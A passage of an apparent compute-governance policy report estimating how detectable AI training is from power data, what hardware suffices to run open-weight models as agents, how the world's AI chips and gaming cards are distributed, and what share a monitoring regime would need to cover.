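Pre-training is the easiest activity to recognise from outside. About once a second, the chips switch from calculating, which takes a lot of power, to exchanging results, which takes less. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a facility's power supply could detect this rhythm. The method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator wasn't hiding, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

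Each observation lasted five minutes, so a 1% rate would mean about three false alarms a day at every site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combine a day's readings, which lets them set the rate at 0.1% per run. The method doesn't depend on trusting the operator or its chips, which is a major advantage for a treaty. But they tested it only on simulated data, and other kinds of computing can also produce the regular cycle it detects.

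Measurements closer to the chip can be more precise. Kimpson and colleagues cite one study that identified training with 97% accuracy using a probe on a GPU's power cables, and another that reached 98.2% using the chip's own readings. In the second study, when operators disguised their workloads, accuracy on the hardest ones fell to between 43% and 87%. Ansari reports 95% accuracy on cloud data covering ten model designs, but only when operators cooperate, and says accuracy drops when training is spread over several providers.

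Reinforcement learning makes training harder to tell from inference. Kimpson and colleagues simulated pre-training, fine-tuning and inference, but not a reinforcement learning run in which most chips spend most of their time generating attempts at tasks. Those chips do the same work as chips serving customers, except that their model weights keep changing. In the CantoneseLLM runs, new weights arrived about every eight minutes for the smaller model and every 15 for the larger, whereas a deployed model can keep the same weights for weeks. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated monitoring chips' memory for such changes as moderately feasible and less than three years away. It also found that the numerical precision a chip uses does not reliably distinguish training from inference.

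A regime can't use power meters or memory checks to tell whether a model's output will become synthetic training data. The model's weights stay fixed while it generates the text, and another company may train on that text months later on different chips. To count this inference as training, a regime would need access to the datasets of later models and records of where the data came from.

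## What hardware does it take to run an existing model as an agent?

Running a trained model takes enough memory to hold its weights and enough memory bandwidth to read them quickly. Arithmetic speed, which most chip rules measure, often matters less. A single gaming card can run a model with about 30 billion parameters as an agent, while the largest open-weight models need up to about 18 H100s.

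### Reading and writing

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together, and in decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. Each token takes about 2*N* operations in both stages, but a different part of the chip limits the speed of each stage.

During prefill, the chip can read a weight from memory once and use it for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs. During decode, each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read all the active weights again for every token. Epoch AI estimated these times for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. It found that arithmetic would take longer than memory reads in prefill and less time in decode, however many users shared the chips.

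An H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If each weight takes half a byte, decoding for one user needs four operations per byte, so the chip uses little more than 1% of its arithmetic speed.

The chip also has to remember the text so far. For every earlier token, each attention layer produces two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which the model needs whenever it writes a new token. The chip stores them in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. In a conventional model, the cache grows by this amount per token:

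- KV cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

A model with 64 layers and eight key-value heads per layer, storing 128 two-byte numbers for each key and each value, needs about 262 kilobytes of cache per token. A 100,000-token context would take 26 gigabytes, which can be more than the weights. Newer designs need much less. Kimi K2.6, for example, compresses its cache to about 35 kilobytes per token.

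### Thirty-two billion parameters on one gaming card

Developers commonly publish weights as 16-bit numbers. Users can round them to fewer bits, a process called quantization, which saves memory at some cost in quality. For a model with 32 billion parameters:

- 16 bits: 32 billion × 2 bytes = 64 GB
- 8 bits: 32 billion × 1 byte = 32 GB
- 4 bits: 32 billion × 0.5 bytes = 16 GB

Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory and reads 1.8 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. The 4-bit version of Qwen 3.8 27B takes up 16 gigabytes, so it fits, and the card can read all its weights about 112 times a second (1,800 ÷ 16). The ordinary way of generating text reads all the weights once for each token, so the card can write at most about 112 tokens a second for one user.

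Real files are somewhat larger than these calculated sizes. Qwen3.8 27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, should take 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits but takes about 17, because some parts stay at higher precision. This leaves up to 15 gigabytes for the context and other software, enough for about 57,000 tokens with the conventional cache described above. But only one in four of the model's 64 layers uses full attention (Le Fil IA, *RadixArk lance DaisyRose-27B, un modèle de 27 milliards de paramètres*, 2026). If each of those layers stores as much per token as a layer in the example, the card could hold about 229,000 tokens, close to the model's limit of 262,144.

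Measured speeds are lower than the theoretical maximum but still high enough for agent work. Mixture-of-experts models are faster because the chip reads only the part of the network that each token uses. Qwen3-Coder-30B uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token. It wrote 190 tokens a second on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, according to Bartlett (2026), *Qwen's coding model came last. Then I read its answers*. That was about five times the speed of a dense 27-billion-parameter model, which uses all its weights for every token, according to InsiderLLM's *Qwen3-Coder on RTX 3090 and 3060*. The dense model therefore wrote about 38 tokens a second, while the card's bandwidth of 936 gigabytes a second would allow at most 55 with a 17-gigabyte file.

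Speculative decoding can exceed the ordinary maximum speed by using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this can triple decoding speed in data centres. Bartlett gained 28% to 42% on the RTX 3090 with a related method.

### A trillion parameters

At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes of memory. Holding it requires at least seven 80-gigabyte H100s, which leaves 60 gigabytes for the context and software. Kimi K2.6's context takes 35 kilobytes per token, so 60 gigabytes could hold the contexts of 13 agents with 128,000 tokens each. In practice, an owner would probably use eight H100s, because H100 servers usually come with that many.

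Seven H100s can together read about 23.5 terabytes a second. Kimi K2.6 activates only about 32 billion parameters per token, so the chips read 16 gigabytes per token, the same as for the smaller model on the gaming card. The theoretical maximum for one user is therefore more than 1,400 tokens a second, compared with 47 if the model were dense.

Delays between chips make that speed unrealistic. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs of a closely related model and found that the chips achieved about 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a fixed delay of five milliseconds per token. At those rates, seven H100s would take about 7.3 milliseconds per token, or roughly 140 tokens a second.

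A large mixture-of-experts model can run without AI chips. A server with 12 channels of ordinary DDR5 memory can hold more than 500 gigabytes and read about 460 gigabytes a second, which allows up to 29 tokens a second when generating each token requires reading 16 gigabytes of weights. The processors would process a long prompt slowly, but someone willing to wait could still run an agent on the server.

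### Batching

A chip that serves several users at once can use batching, which means reading a weight from memory once and using it to compute the next token for every user. Each user's KV cache still needs its own space in memory and has to be read separately.

Batching helps even on one gaming card. Suppose an RTX 5090 runs the 17-gigabyte Qwen3.8 27B with 100,000 tokens of context for each agent, and stores the cache at 8 bits, which takes 3.3 gigabytes per agent. The theoretical speeds are:

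- One agent: 1,800 ÷ (17 + 3.3) ≈ 89 tokens per second
- Four agents: 4 × 1,800 ÷ (17 + 13.1) ≈ 239 tokens per second in total

Four agents sharing the card produce 2.7 times as much text as one, although each runs a third more slowly. Together they use about 30 of the card's 32 gigabytes of memory, so there is no room for a fifth.

Data centres can batch far more users. Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips produces more total text with each added user until it serves about 870 users with 8,000-token prompts. The chips' arithmetic speed then limits total output. With 25,000-token prompts, the rack reaches this limit at about 130 users. Batching doesn't change the minimum hardware that one person needs to run a model.

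### Old chips and gaming cards

The table shows the same calculations for four chips. The last two columns are for a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, assuming prefill runs at half of each chip's peak 16-bit speed.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Memory | Bandwidth | Time to read 100,000 tokens | Maximum writing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 419 trillion | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 31 seconds | 112 tokens/s |
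| A100 (80 GB version) | 312 trillion | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 41 seconds | 125 tokens/s |
| H100 | 989 trillion | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 13 seconds | 209 tokens/s |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 86 seconds | 250 tokens/s |

The reading times leave out attention, which could nearly double them for a prompt this long. The RTX 5090 also does arithmetic half as fast when it adds up results at the higher precision that training normally uses.

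The H20, built for the Chinese market, is the slowest of the four at reading and the fastest at writing. The A100, released in 2020, has less than a third of the H100's arithmetic speed but 60% of its memory bandwidth. The 2.7 × 10²⁴-operation training run that takes 1,000 H100s about 63 days would take 1,000 A100s about 200 days. The A100 takes only 1.7 times as long as the H100 to write text for one user.

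Older chips also stay useful for inference because running a particular model takes the same memory and the same number of operations per token as when it was released. The compute used for frontier training, by contrast, has been rising about fivefold a year, so the number of A100s needed for such a run rises just as fast. As developers release better small models, an old chip can also run more capable agents than it could when it was new. Even the 32-gigabyte version of the V100, a 2017 chip that falls outside the main US export control, has enough memory bandwidth to generate about 56 tokens a second with a 16-gigabyte model.

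Old chips use more electricity than new ones for the same batched work, and they often lack support for the newest number formats. These drawbacks matter most to a company that sells tokens at scale.

### What agents add

An agent calls the model again after each step, and every call includes the record of earlier steps, so the model processes far more tokens than it generates. When Artificial Analysis ran Qwen3.8 27B through its main set of tests, many of them agentic, the model processed 9.87 billion input tokens and generated 128 million, a ratio of 77 to 1. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, tasks averaged 28.8 minutes each at 64 tokens a second, which implies about 110,000 output tokens per task.

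A gaming card is fast enough for this. If an RTX 5090 sustained 64 tokens a second, about 60% of its maximum for this model, it could finish 50 such tasks a day. That rate depends on the KV cache. At 77 input tokens per output token, an average task would involve about 8.5 million input tokens, and processing all of them afresh would add at least 37 minutes of arithmetic to each task.

Long contexts strain data centres too. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips generate about 40 times fewer tokens when each request has 128,000 input tokens instead of 8,000.

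The main limit for someone with one card is time. Writing ten million tokens at 64 a second takes about 43 hours. For repeated sampling, ten cards can do the work of one in a tenth of the time.

### How capable are the models that fit?

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single RTX 5090 matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024.

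The closest thing to an update is Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). In April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting on the company's Intelligence Index, and Google's Gemma 4 31B matched it at the low setting. Gemma 4 31B came out eight months after GPT-5, which fits the earlier range, although the comparison is only with GPT-5's low setting. The small models were stronger on agentic tests. Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on the company's agentic index, against 46 for GPT-5. But on a factual test that penalises wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10, because a small model can store less knowledge.

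Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the August version of the index, one point below two open-weight models with 28 and 63 times as many parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, from the same month, gives the scores of the two strongest open-weight models, and the investor Tomasz Tunguz gives their sizes. The table also gives the minimum hardware needed to hold each model's weights.

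| Model | Parameters | Index score, August 2026 | Weights at 4 bits | Minimum hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 52 | 17 GB (actual file) | One gaming card |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 53 | 377 GB | 5 H100s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | 53 | 850 GB | 11 H100s |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 58 | 1,200 GB | 15 H100s, with no room for context |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 60 | 1,400 GB | 18 H100s |

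With their weights stored at 4 bits each, all of these models except the largest, Kimi K3, would fit within the 1,280 gigabytes of memory that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. The smallest needs only a fortieth of that. Kimi K3 would also fit if its weights were rounded to 3 bits, though its quality would probably suffer.

The index makes the gap look smaller than it is on hard agent tasks. Artificial Analysis later replaced several of the tests with harder ones, and Qwen3.8 27B now scores 20. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a command line, the model scores 73.0% on version 2.1 but only 5.6% on the harder version 4.1. The start-up RadixArk used reinforcement learning to produce a new model of the same size, DaisyRose-27B, which raised the version 4.1 score to 12.0%. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, the score rose from 42.2% to 46.2%. Le Fil IA notes that RadixArk published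 these scores itself and reported the better of its 16-bit and 8-bit runs. The 8-bit version takes about 28 gigabytes, so an RTX 5090 would have little room left for an agent's context.

Artificial Analysis also has a Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. Qwen3.8 27B scores 283 on it at its low reasoning setting, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model of any size, and 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best proprietary model. One card can do better than 283 suggests. More reasoning raises Qwen3.8 27B's score on the main index from 16 to 20, and two newer small models, Qwen4 35B A3B and Inkling 2 Mini, have overtaken it on the Progress Index.

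### How far behind are the largest open-weight models?

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capability index was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the lag at about three months.

Later estimates of the delay range from two to seven months. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) combined four agentic benchmarks and measured how long open models took to match the first strong closed agents. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Open models had needed 8.5 months to catch up with o1. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the delay halves with each generation of models. The Claude comparison roughly supports this,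 but the GPT-5.2 comparison shows a much smaller fall. A trend across three generations is also weak evidence about the next one.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag on the Progress Index. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, its score matched one that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These figures compare released models, so they don't count the time that companies used stronger models internally.

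### What the scores miss

The small gaps may partly reflect how developers train for tests. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, which would make their real lag longer. Cloutier and colleagues explain that developers can build reinforcement learning tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark. They preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their own combination of tests.

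Open-weight models lag further behind closed models on tests whose questions are private. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, they were about eight to ten months behind on the private ones and four to six months behind on the public ones. Tuning to the public tests is a plausible reason. Faulty hosting could also lower the private scores, because testers often run open models through outside companies to keep the questions secret.

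People who use small models as agents report problems that benchmark scores don't reflect. Inkling 2 Mini has 26 billion parameters, about three billion of them active, and writes around 200 tokens a second on two RTX 3090s. It beats Qwen3.8 27B on most published coding benchmarks. But it did worse than Qwen in the first independent test of real coding work because it read the code without changing any files, according to Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026).

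Alex Ellis, who runs a small software company, found a local model useful enough to pay for its workstation card within two or three months. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026) still would not trust it to work unsupervised. Its worst faults were endless loops and invented facts, which showed up most when users quantized the model to fit a gaming card. So although the first worked example shows that the model will run, quantizing it to fit a gaming card may make it less reliable as an agent. Ellis was writing about models from before Qwen3.8, so newer ones may do better.

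Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, six to seven months behind closed models in that area, compared with an average of four months for general ability. Yet GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. If GLM-5.3 is about the same size as GLM-5.2, its weights would fit on five H100s at 4 bits, less than a third of the number the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored.

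## How dispersed is the world's inference hardware?

A few companies own most of the world's inference capacity, although millions of people own computers with enough memory to run some language model. At the end of 2025, five American companies owned about 71% of the computing power in the world's AI chips. Gaming cards and personal computers that can run a capable agent probably added about a tenth to the total, though that estimate is rough.

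### The stock of AI chips

Chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of these chips weren't running yet, because installation takes weeks or months. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running if chips go into service one quarter after their sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters.

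The estimate covers AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, but Epoch AI expects this to make little difference because recent sales make up most of the total. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year.

The world's stock of AI chips tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million that year. The computing power that companies add each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that rate holds throughout 2026, this year's sales will reach about 33 million and the stock will pass 50 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter. That is more than OpenAI was using in total at the end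 of 2025.

### Owners and locations

The most detailed ownership figures are from the end of 2025. The table combines the 20 million total with ownership shares from Epoch AI and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

| Owner | Share of the world's AI compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% | about 14 million |
| Google alone (included above) | about 25% | about 5 million |
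| Chinese companies | just over 5% | about 1 million |
| Everyone else | about 24% | about 5 million |

Ownership is becoming more concentrated. The five American companies had 63% at the start of 2024, and the Chinese share has fallen over time.

"Everyone else" includes dozens of smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, businesses that buy their own chips, and research laboratories. It also includes many of the projects that governments outside the United States support in the national interest, which made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI notes that companies, not states, appear to own most of these. The largest specialist cloud company, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of data centres. If its chips deliver as much computing power per megawatt as OpenAI's, it has about 780,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of the world total.

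American companies also build data centres abroad, so the location of chips has to be estimated separately from their ownership. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production figures that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese figure is higher than China's ownership share partly because the ownership share covers only chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels.

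Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $25,000 for an H100, the $3.2 billion gap would buy at most 128,000 chips, and fewer in practice because servers contain other expensive parts. That is under 1% of the world's stock, but it shows that tens of thousands of chips can move without appearing correctly in official records.

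Individual sites are also getting larger. The largest AI data centre had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months. By the end of 2025, Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana had about 470,000. At that size, 34 sites could hold all 16 million H100-equivalents then in service. The actual number of sites is far higher, since the large data centres that Epoch AI tracks individually still hold only a minority of the world's AI compute. So the chips are less concentrated by site than by owner.

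### Users

A cloud company may own a chip while another company decides what runs on it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, has rented its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned the chips.

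| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million chips, which is 38% of those in service if installation takes one quarter and 51% if it takes two. So Epoch AI's conclusion that these developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute depends on chips being installed fairly quickly.

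The five developers used only part of the 6.1 million to serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, which would put its inference at about 870,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If the five developers used half of their chips to serve customers, that was about 3 million, or between a fifth and a quarter of the chips in service. Their research also used inference, for example in reinforcement learning.

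The figure for OpenAI probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Those chips could raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter.

Smaller language-model companies use some of the remaining chips, and other companies use some to run open-weight models. Many chips are used for work that has little to do with chatbots or agents, such as generating images, studying proteins or choosing what appears in social media feeds. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought Meta divided its chips about equally between its leading AI models and its systems for recommending posts and advertisements. An owner could switch many of these chips to running agents, so a survey of who runs agents today would understate the capacity available for running them.

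### Older data-centre chips

Nvidia's A100 is the main older chip that can still run large models. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 1.02 million A100s sold in 2022 and 2023, including the A800 version for China. Each counts as slightly less than a third of an H100, so they total 320,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6% of the stock at the end of 2025. This total omits chips sold before 2022, including Nvidia's V100s.

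H100-equivalents understate what these chips can do for inference, which depends more on memory bandwidth. If all the A100s were the 80-gigabyte version, their combined bandwidth would equal that of about 600,000 H100s. The difference is much greater for the H20, Nvidia's chip for China. Nvidia sold about 960,000 H20s in 2024, which count as only 144,000 H100-equivalents but have the memory bandwidth of 1.15 million H100s.

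A server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits per parameter. A million A100s would fill about 125,000 such servers. Many A100s are probably in large cloud data centres today, but they could spread to smaller owners as cloud companies replace them.

The next generation to age will be much larger. Nvidia had sold about 3.6 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2024.

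### Gaming cards and personal computers

Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips, so its 20 million total excludes every gaming card. A rough estimate of the cards that can run a capable agent needs three assumptions:

- **Number in use.** Manufacturers sell 35 million desktop graphics cards a year, and each stays in use for five years. That gives 175 million cards.
- **Memory.** Three per cent have at least 24 gigabytes, enough for the 17-gigabyte version of Qwen3.8 27B and some context. That leaves about 5.3 million cards.
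- **Speed.** Each is a third as fast as an H100, the ratio that Baker and colleagues use for high-end gaming cards. The total is about 1.75 million H100-equivalents.

The memory share is the weakest assumption. At 1% the total falls to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, and at 10% it rises to 5.8 million, nearly as many as the five leading developers were using. The assumed speed is also high for older cards.

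Counting every gaming card gives a very different answer. If the average card is a fifteenth as fast as an H100, the 175 million cards together have the arithmetic speed of almost 12 million H100s, about as much as the low estimate of AI chips in service. But most of these cards have too little memory for a 17-gigabyte model. They could run smaller models, or keep part of a larger one in the computer's ordinary memory and run it much more slowly.

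Some personal computers, including recent Macs, share one pool of memory between the processor and graphics. Those with the most memory can hold models that would not fit on any gaming card, but they do arithmetic slowly. If three million such machines are in use and each is a twentieth as fast as an H100, they add the equivalent of 150,000 H100s.

The central estimates for capable consumer hardware add up to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the AI chip stock at the end of 2025. The total is 0.7 million with the lower memory shares and 6 million with the higher ones.

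### From chips to agents

Epoch AI estimated how many agents the large data centres could run by modelling the 48,000 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025. Each rack connects 72 chips, or about 3.5 million in total, and together the racks make up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute. Epoch assumed that all the racks run Kimi K2.6 and generate at least 35 tokens a second for each user, about the minimum speed that feels acceptable.

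Dividing total output by 35 gives the number of agents that could write at the same time. For prompts of 25,000 tokens:

- 6 billion ÷ 35 ≈ 171 million agents
- 171 million ÷ 3.46 million chips ≈ 50 agents per chip

| Prompt length | Output, tokens per second | Agents writing at once | Agents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 571 million | about 165 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 171 million | about 50 |
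| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | about 4 |

These numbers are too low for real agents. In the model, chips process the entire prompt again for every 1,000 tokens they write, whereas a well-run system keeps an agent's earlier steps in memory. The model also leaves out the time agents spend waiting for tools, when other agents can use the chip.

Other assumptions make the numbers too high. Owners use many of these chips for research or other work, not for serving agents. Epoch AI also thinks Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5, so the same chips could probably run fewer agents on a leading closed model.

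The benchmark in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) provides a check on the calculation. It replays recorded coding sessions of up to 200 steps and adds agents until the system can no longer meet its speed targets. Prompts average about 27,000 tokens, and systems may keep earlier steps in memory. Nvidia's GB300 rack ran 57.5 agents per chip with DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of 50, but the match is partly luck, because DeepSeek V4 Pro is larger than Kimi K2.6 and the benchmark's speed targets range from 20 to 180 tokens a second.

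### Why smaller systems do worse

In the same test, an H200 could run only 1.4 agents. A GB300 ran 41 times as many, although it has only a few times the H200's arithmetic speed. Better software may close some of the gap, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200. But large racks have two advantages that software can't fully remove.

The first is room for contexts. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits, and each 128,000-token context needs about 4.5 gigabytes more. A server with eight H100s has 140 gigabytes left after loading the model, enough for 31 contexts, or about four per chip. A rack of 72 GB200 chips has 13.4 terabytes of memory, so after loading the same model it has room for about 2,900 contexts, or 40 per chip.

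Large batches are the other advantage. Operators can have the chips read one user's prompt while they write another user's answer, a technique called chunked prefill that keeps both arithmetic units and memory busy. The time for a batch is then roughly the longer of the total arithmetic time and the total memory time. For *B* users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, Epoch AI's calculations for a GB200 rack give:

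- arithmetic time ≈ 1.5 × *B* milliseconds
- memory time ≈ 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds

The fixed 869 milliseconds is the time the rack needs to read all the weights once for each of the 1,000 output tokens. With 100 users, the batch takes 919 milliseconds and the rack generates about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, the batch takes 1.3 seconds and the rack generates about 667,000 tokens a second. These speeds are ideal, and Epoch AI estimates the rack's output at about 400,000 tokens a second after allowing for hardware losses and speculative decoding.

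Larger models widen the gap. In a different test of coding agents, Nvidia reports that GB300 racks produced up to 15 times more output per megawatt than H200 servers when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times more when running Kimi K3. These are Nvidia's figures for a product it sells, but a wider gap for Kimi K3 makes sense because, even at 4 bits, its weights don't fit in the 1,128 gigabytes of memory in an eight-chip H200 server.

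Gaming cards are at an even greater disadvantage with such models. Holding Kimi K2.6 takes at least 16 RTX 5090s, which together have 12 gigabytes left, enough for two 128,000-token contexts. The cards also exchange data over much slower connections than the chips in a rack.

Consumer cards do better with a model that fits on one card. A 24-gigabyte card running the 17-gigabyte Qwen3.8 27B can hold two agents, each with 100,000 tokens of context. An RTX 3090 could in theory write about 40 tokens a second for both. If all 5.3 million capable cards did this, they could run about ten million agents. At 57.5 agents per chip, the 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could run about 86 million agents on a much stronger model. Consumer hardware therefore has a small share of the world's capacity for agents, though ten million is still a very large number.

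### Inference capacity is growing faster than compute

Arithmetic speed is a poor guide to inference performance, so Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index that also accounts for memory and connections between chips. Li's November follow-up, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied the index to chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute.

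Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives about 1.8, so the world's chips could run almost 80% more agents per unit of compute than a year earlier. A regime that limited the chips' total arithmetic speed would have missed much of this growth. Epoch AI's May model had predicted a smaller difference, with memory bandwidth growing 4.1-fold a year and compute 3.4-fold.

Much of the gain comes from new chips, which mostly go to large data centres. If this continues, older chips and gaming cards will make up a shrinking share of the world's capacity to run agents, though their absolute capacity need not fall, because owners can keep using them.

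Growing demand and rising rental prices give owners more reason to keep old chips such as the A100 running. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply, and the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% since the start of 2026.

### What large data centres leave out

The table shows how much capacity a regime would have reached at the end of 2025, assuming that the named companies keep nearly all their chips in large data centres. AI chips and capable consumer hardware totalled about 21.9 million H100-equivalents at that time.

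| Hardware covered | H100-equivalents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The five largest owners | 14.2 million | 65% |
| Those five, CoreWeave and xAI | 15.6 million | 71% |
| All AI chips | 20 million | 91% |

A regime that covered only large data centres would have reached between 71% and 91% of the total (the last two rows), depending on how many of the other owners' chips were in large facilities. With the higher estimate for gaming cards, the range is 60–77%. Large data centres would have a greater share of the world's capacity to run agents, since they use each chip more efficiently.

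On the central estimate, between 1.9 and 6.3 million H100-equivalents would remain outside. Even the low end is more than OpenAI was using at the time, although nobody could combine millions of home computers into anything as useful as OpenAI's data centres. Small clusters of AI chips are easier to use. If 1% of the world's AI chips were in small clusters, that would be 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 25,000 eight-chip servers. Each server could run a trillion-parameter model. How much these servers matter to a regime depends on how few are needed to cause serious harm.

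## Does required coverage grow as inference matters more?

Required coverage depends mostly on how many copies of a model someone needs to cause harm. If one copy is enough, a regime has to cover every machine that can run it, but if the harm takes a million copies working at once, the regime can miss some hardware. Heavier inference lets it miss more, because each copy uses more chips. Better algorithms push required coverage up, because they keep reducing the hardware needed for a given level of capability.

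### When one copy is enough

Someone who wants a model's help to design one pathogen or break into one network needs a single machine for a few hours or days. To prevent such uses, the regime has to cover the smallest machine that can run a capable enough model. A trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2.6 needs about seven H100s, or an ordinary server with plenty of memory if the user accepts slower output. Qwen3.8 27B runs on one gaming card.

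Once a dangerous model fits on a gaming card, no feasible level of coverage is enough. By the rough estimate in the previous section, about 5.3 million gaming cards have enough memory for Qwen3.8 27B. A regime that covered 99.9% of them would leave out 5,300, and any one of those could run a dangerous model of that size.

Partial coverage could still lower the chance of misuse if attackers had to use whatever card they already owned. Suppose one owner in a million would misuse such a model. With 5.3 million owners, the chance that at least one would do so is over 99%, and covering a random 90% of the cards would cut it to 41%. But a determined attacker can buy or borrow an uncovered card, so the real reduction would be much smaller.

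In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined benchmark results for more than 5,000 language models and concluded that agentic workflows and compression methods such as quantization have brought some capabilities once limited to frontier systems to consumer devices. Small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real agent work, so this doesn't show that a model on a gaming card can do everything last year's best model could. But it could still cause a one-copy harm if it does the required task well enough.

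Heavier inference can make such a harm easier to catch if the attacker is in a hurry. A job of ten million tokens takes one card about 43 hours. If the job needed a hundred times as many tokens, an attacker who could wait six months would still need only one card, but finishing in 43 hours would take a hundred. A hundred high-end cards equal about 33 H100s, which is over the MIRI draft's limit for unmonitored clusters.

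### When the harm takes many agents

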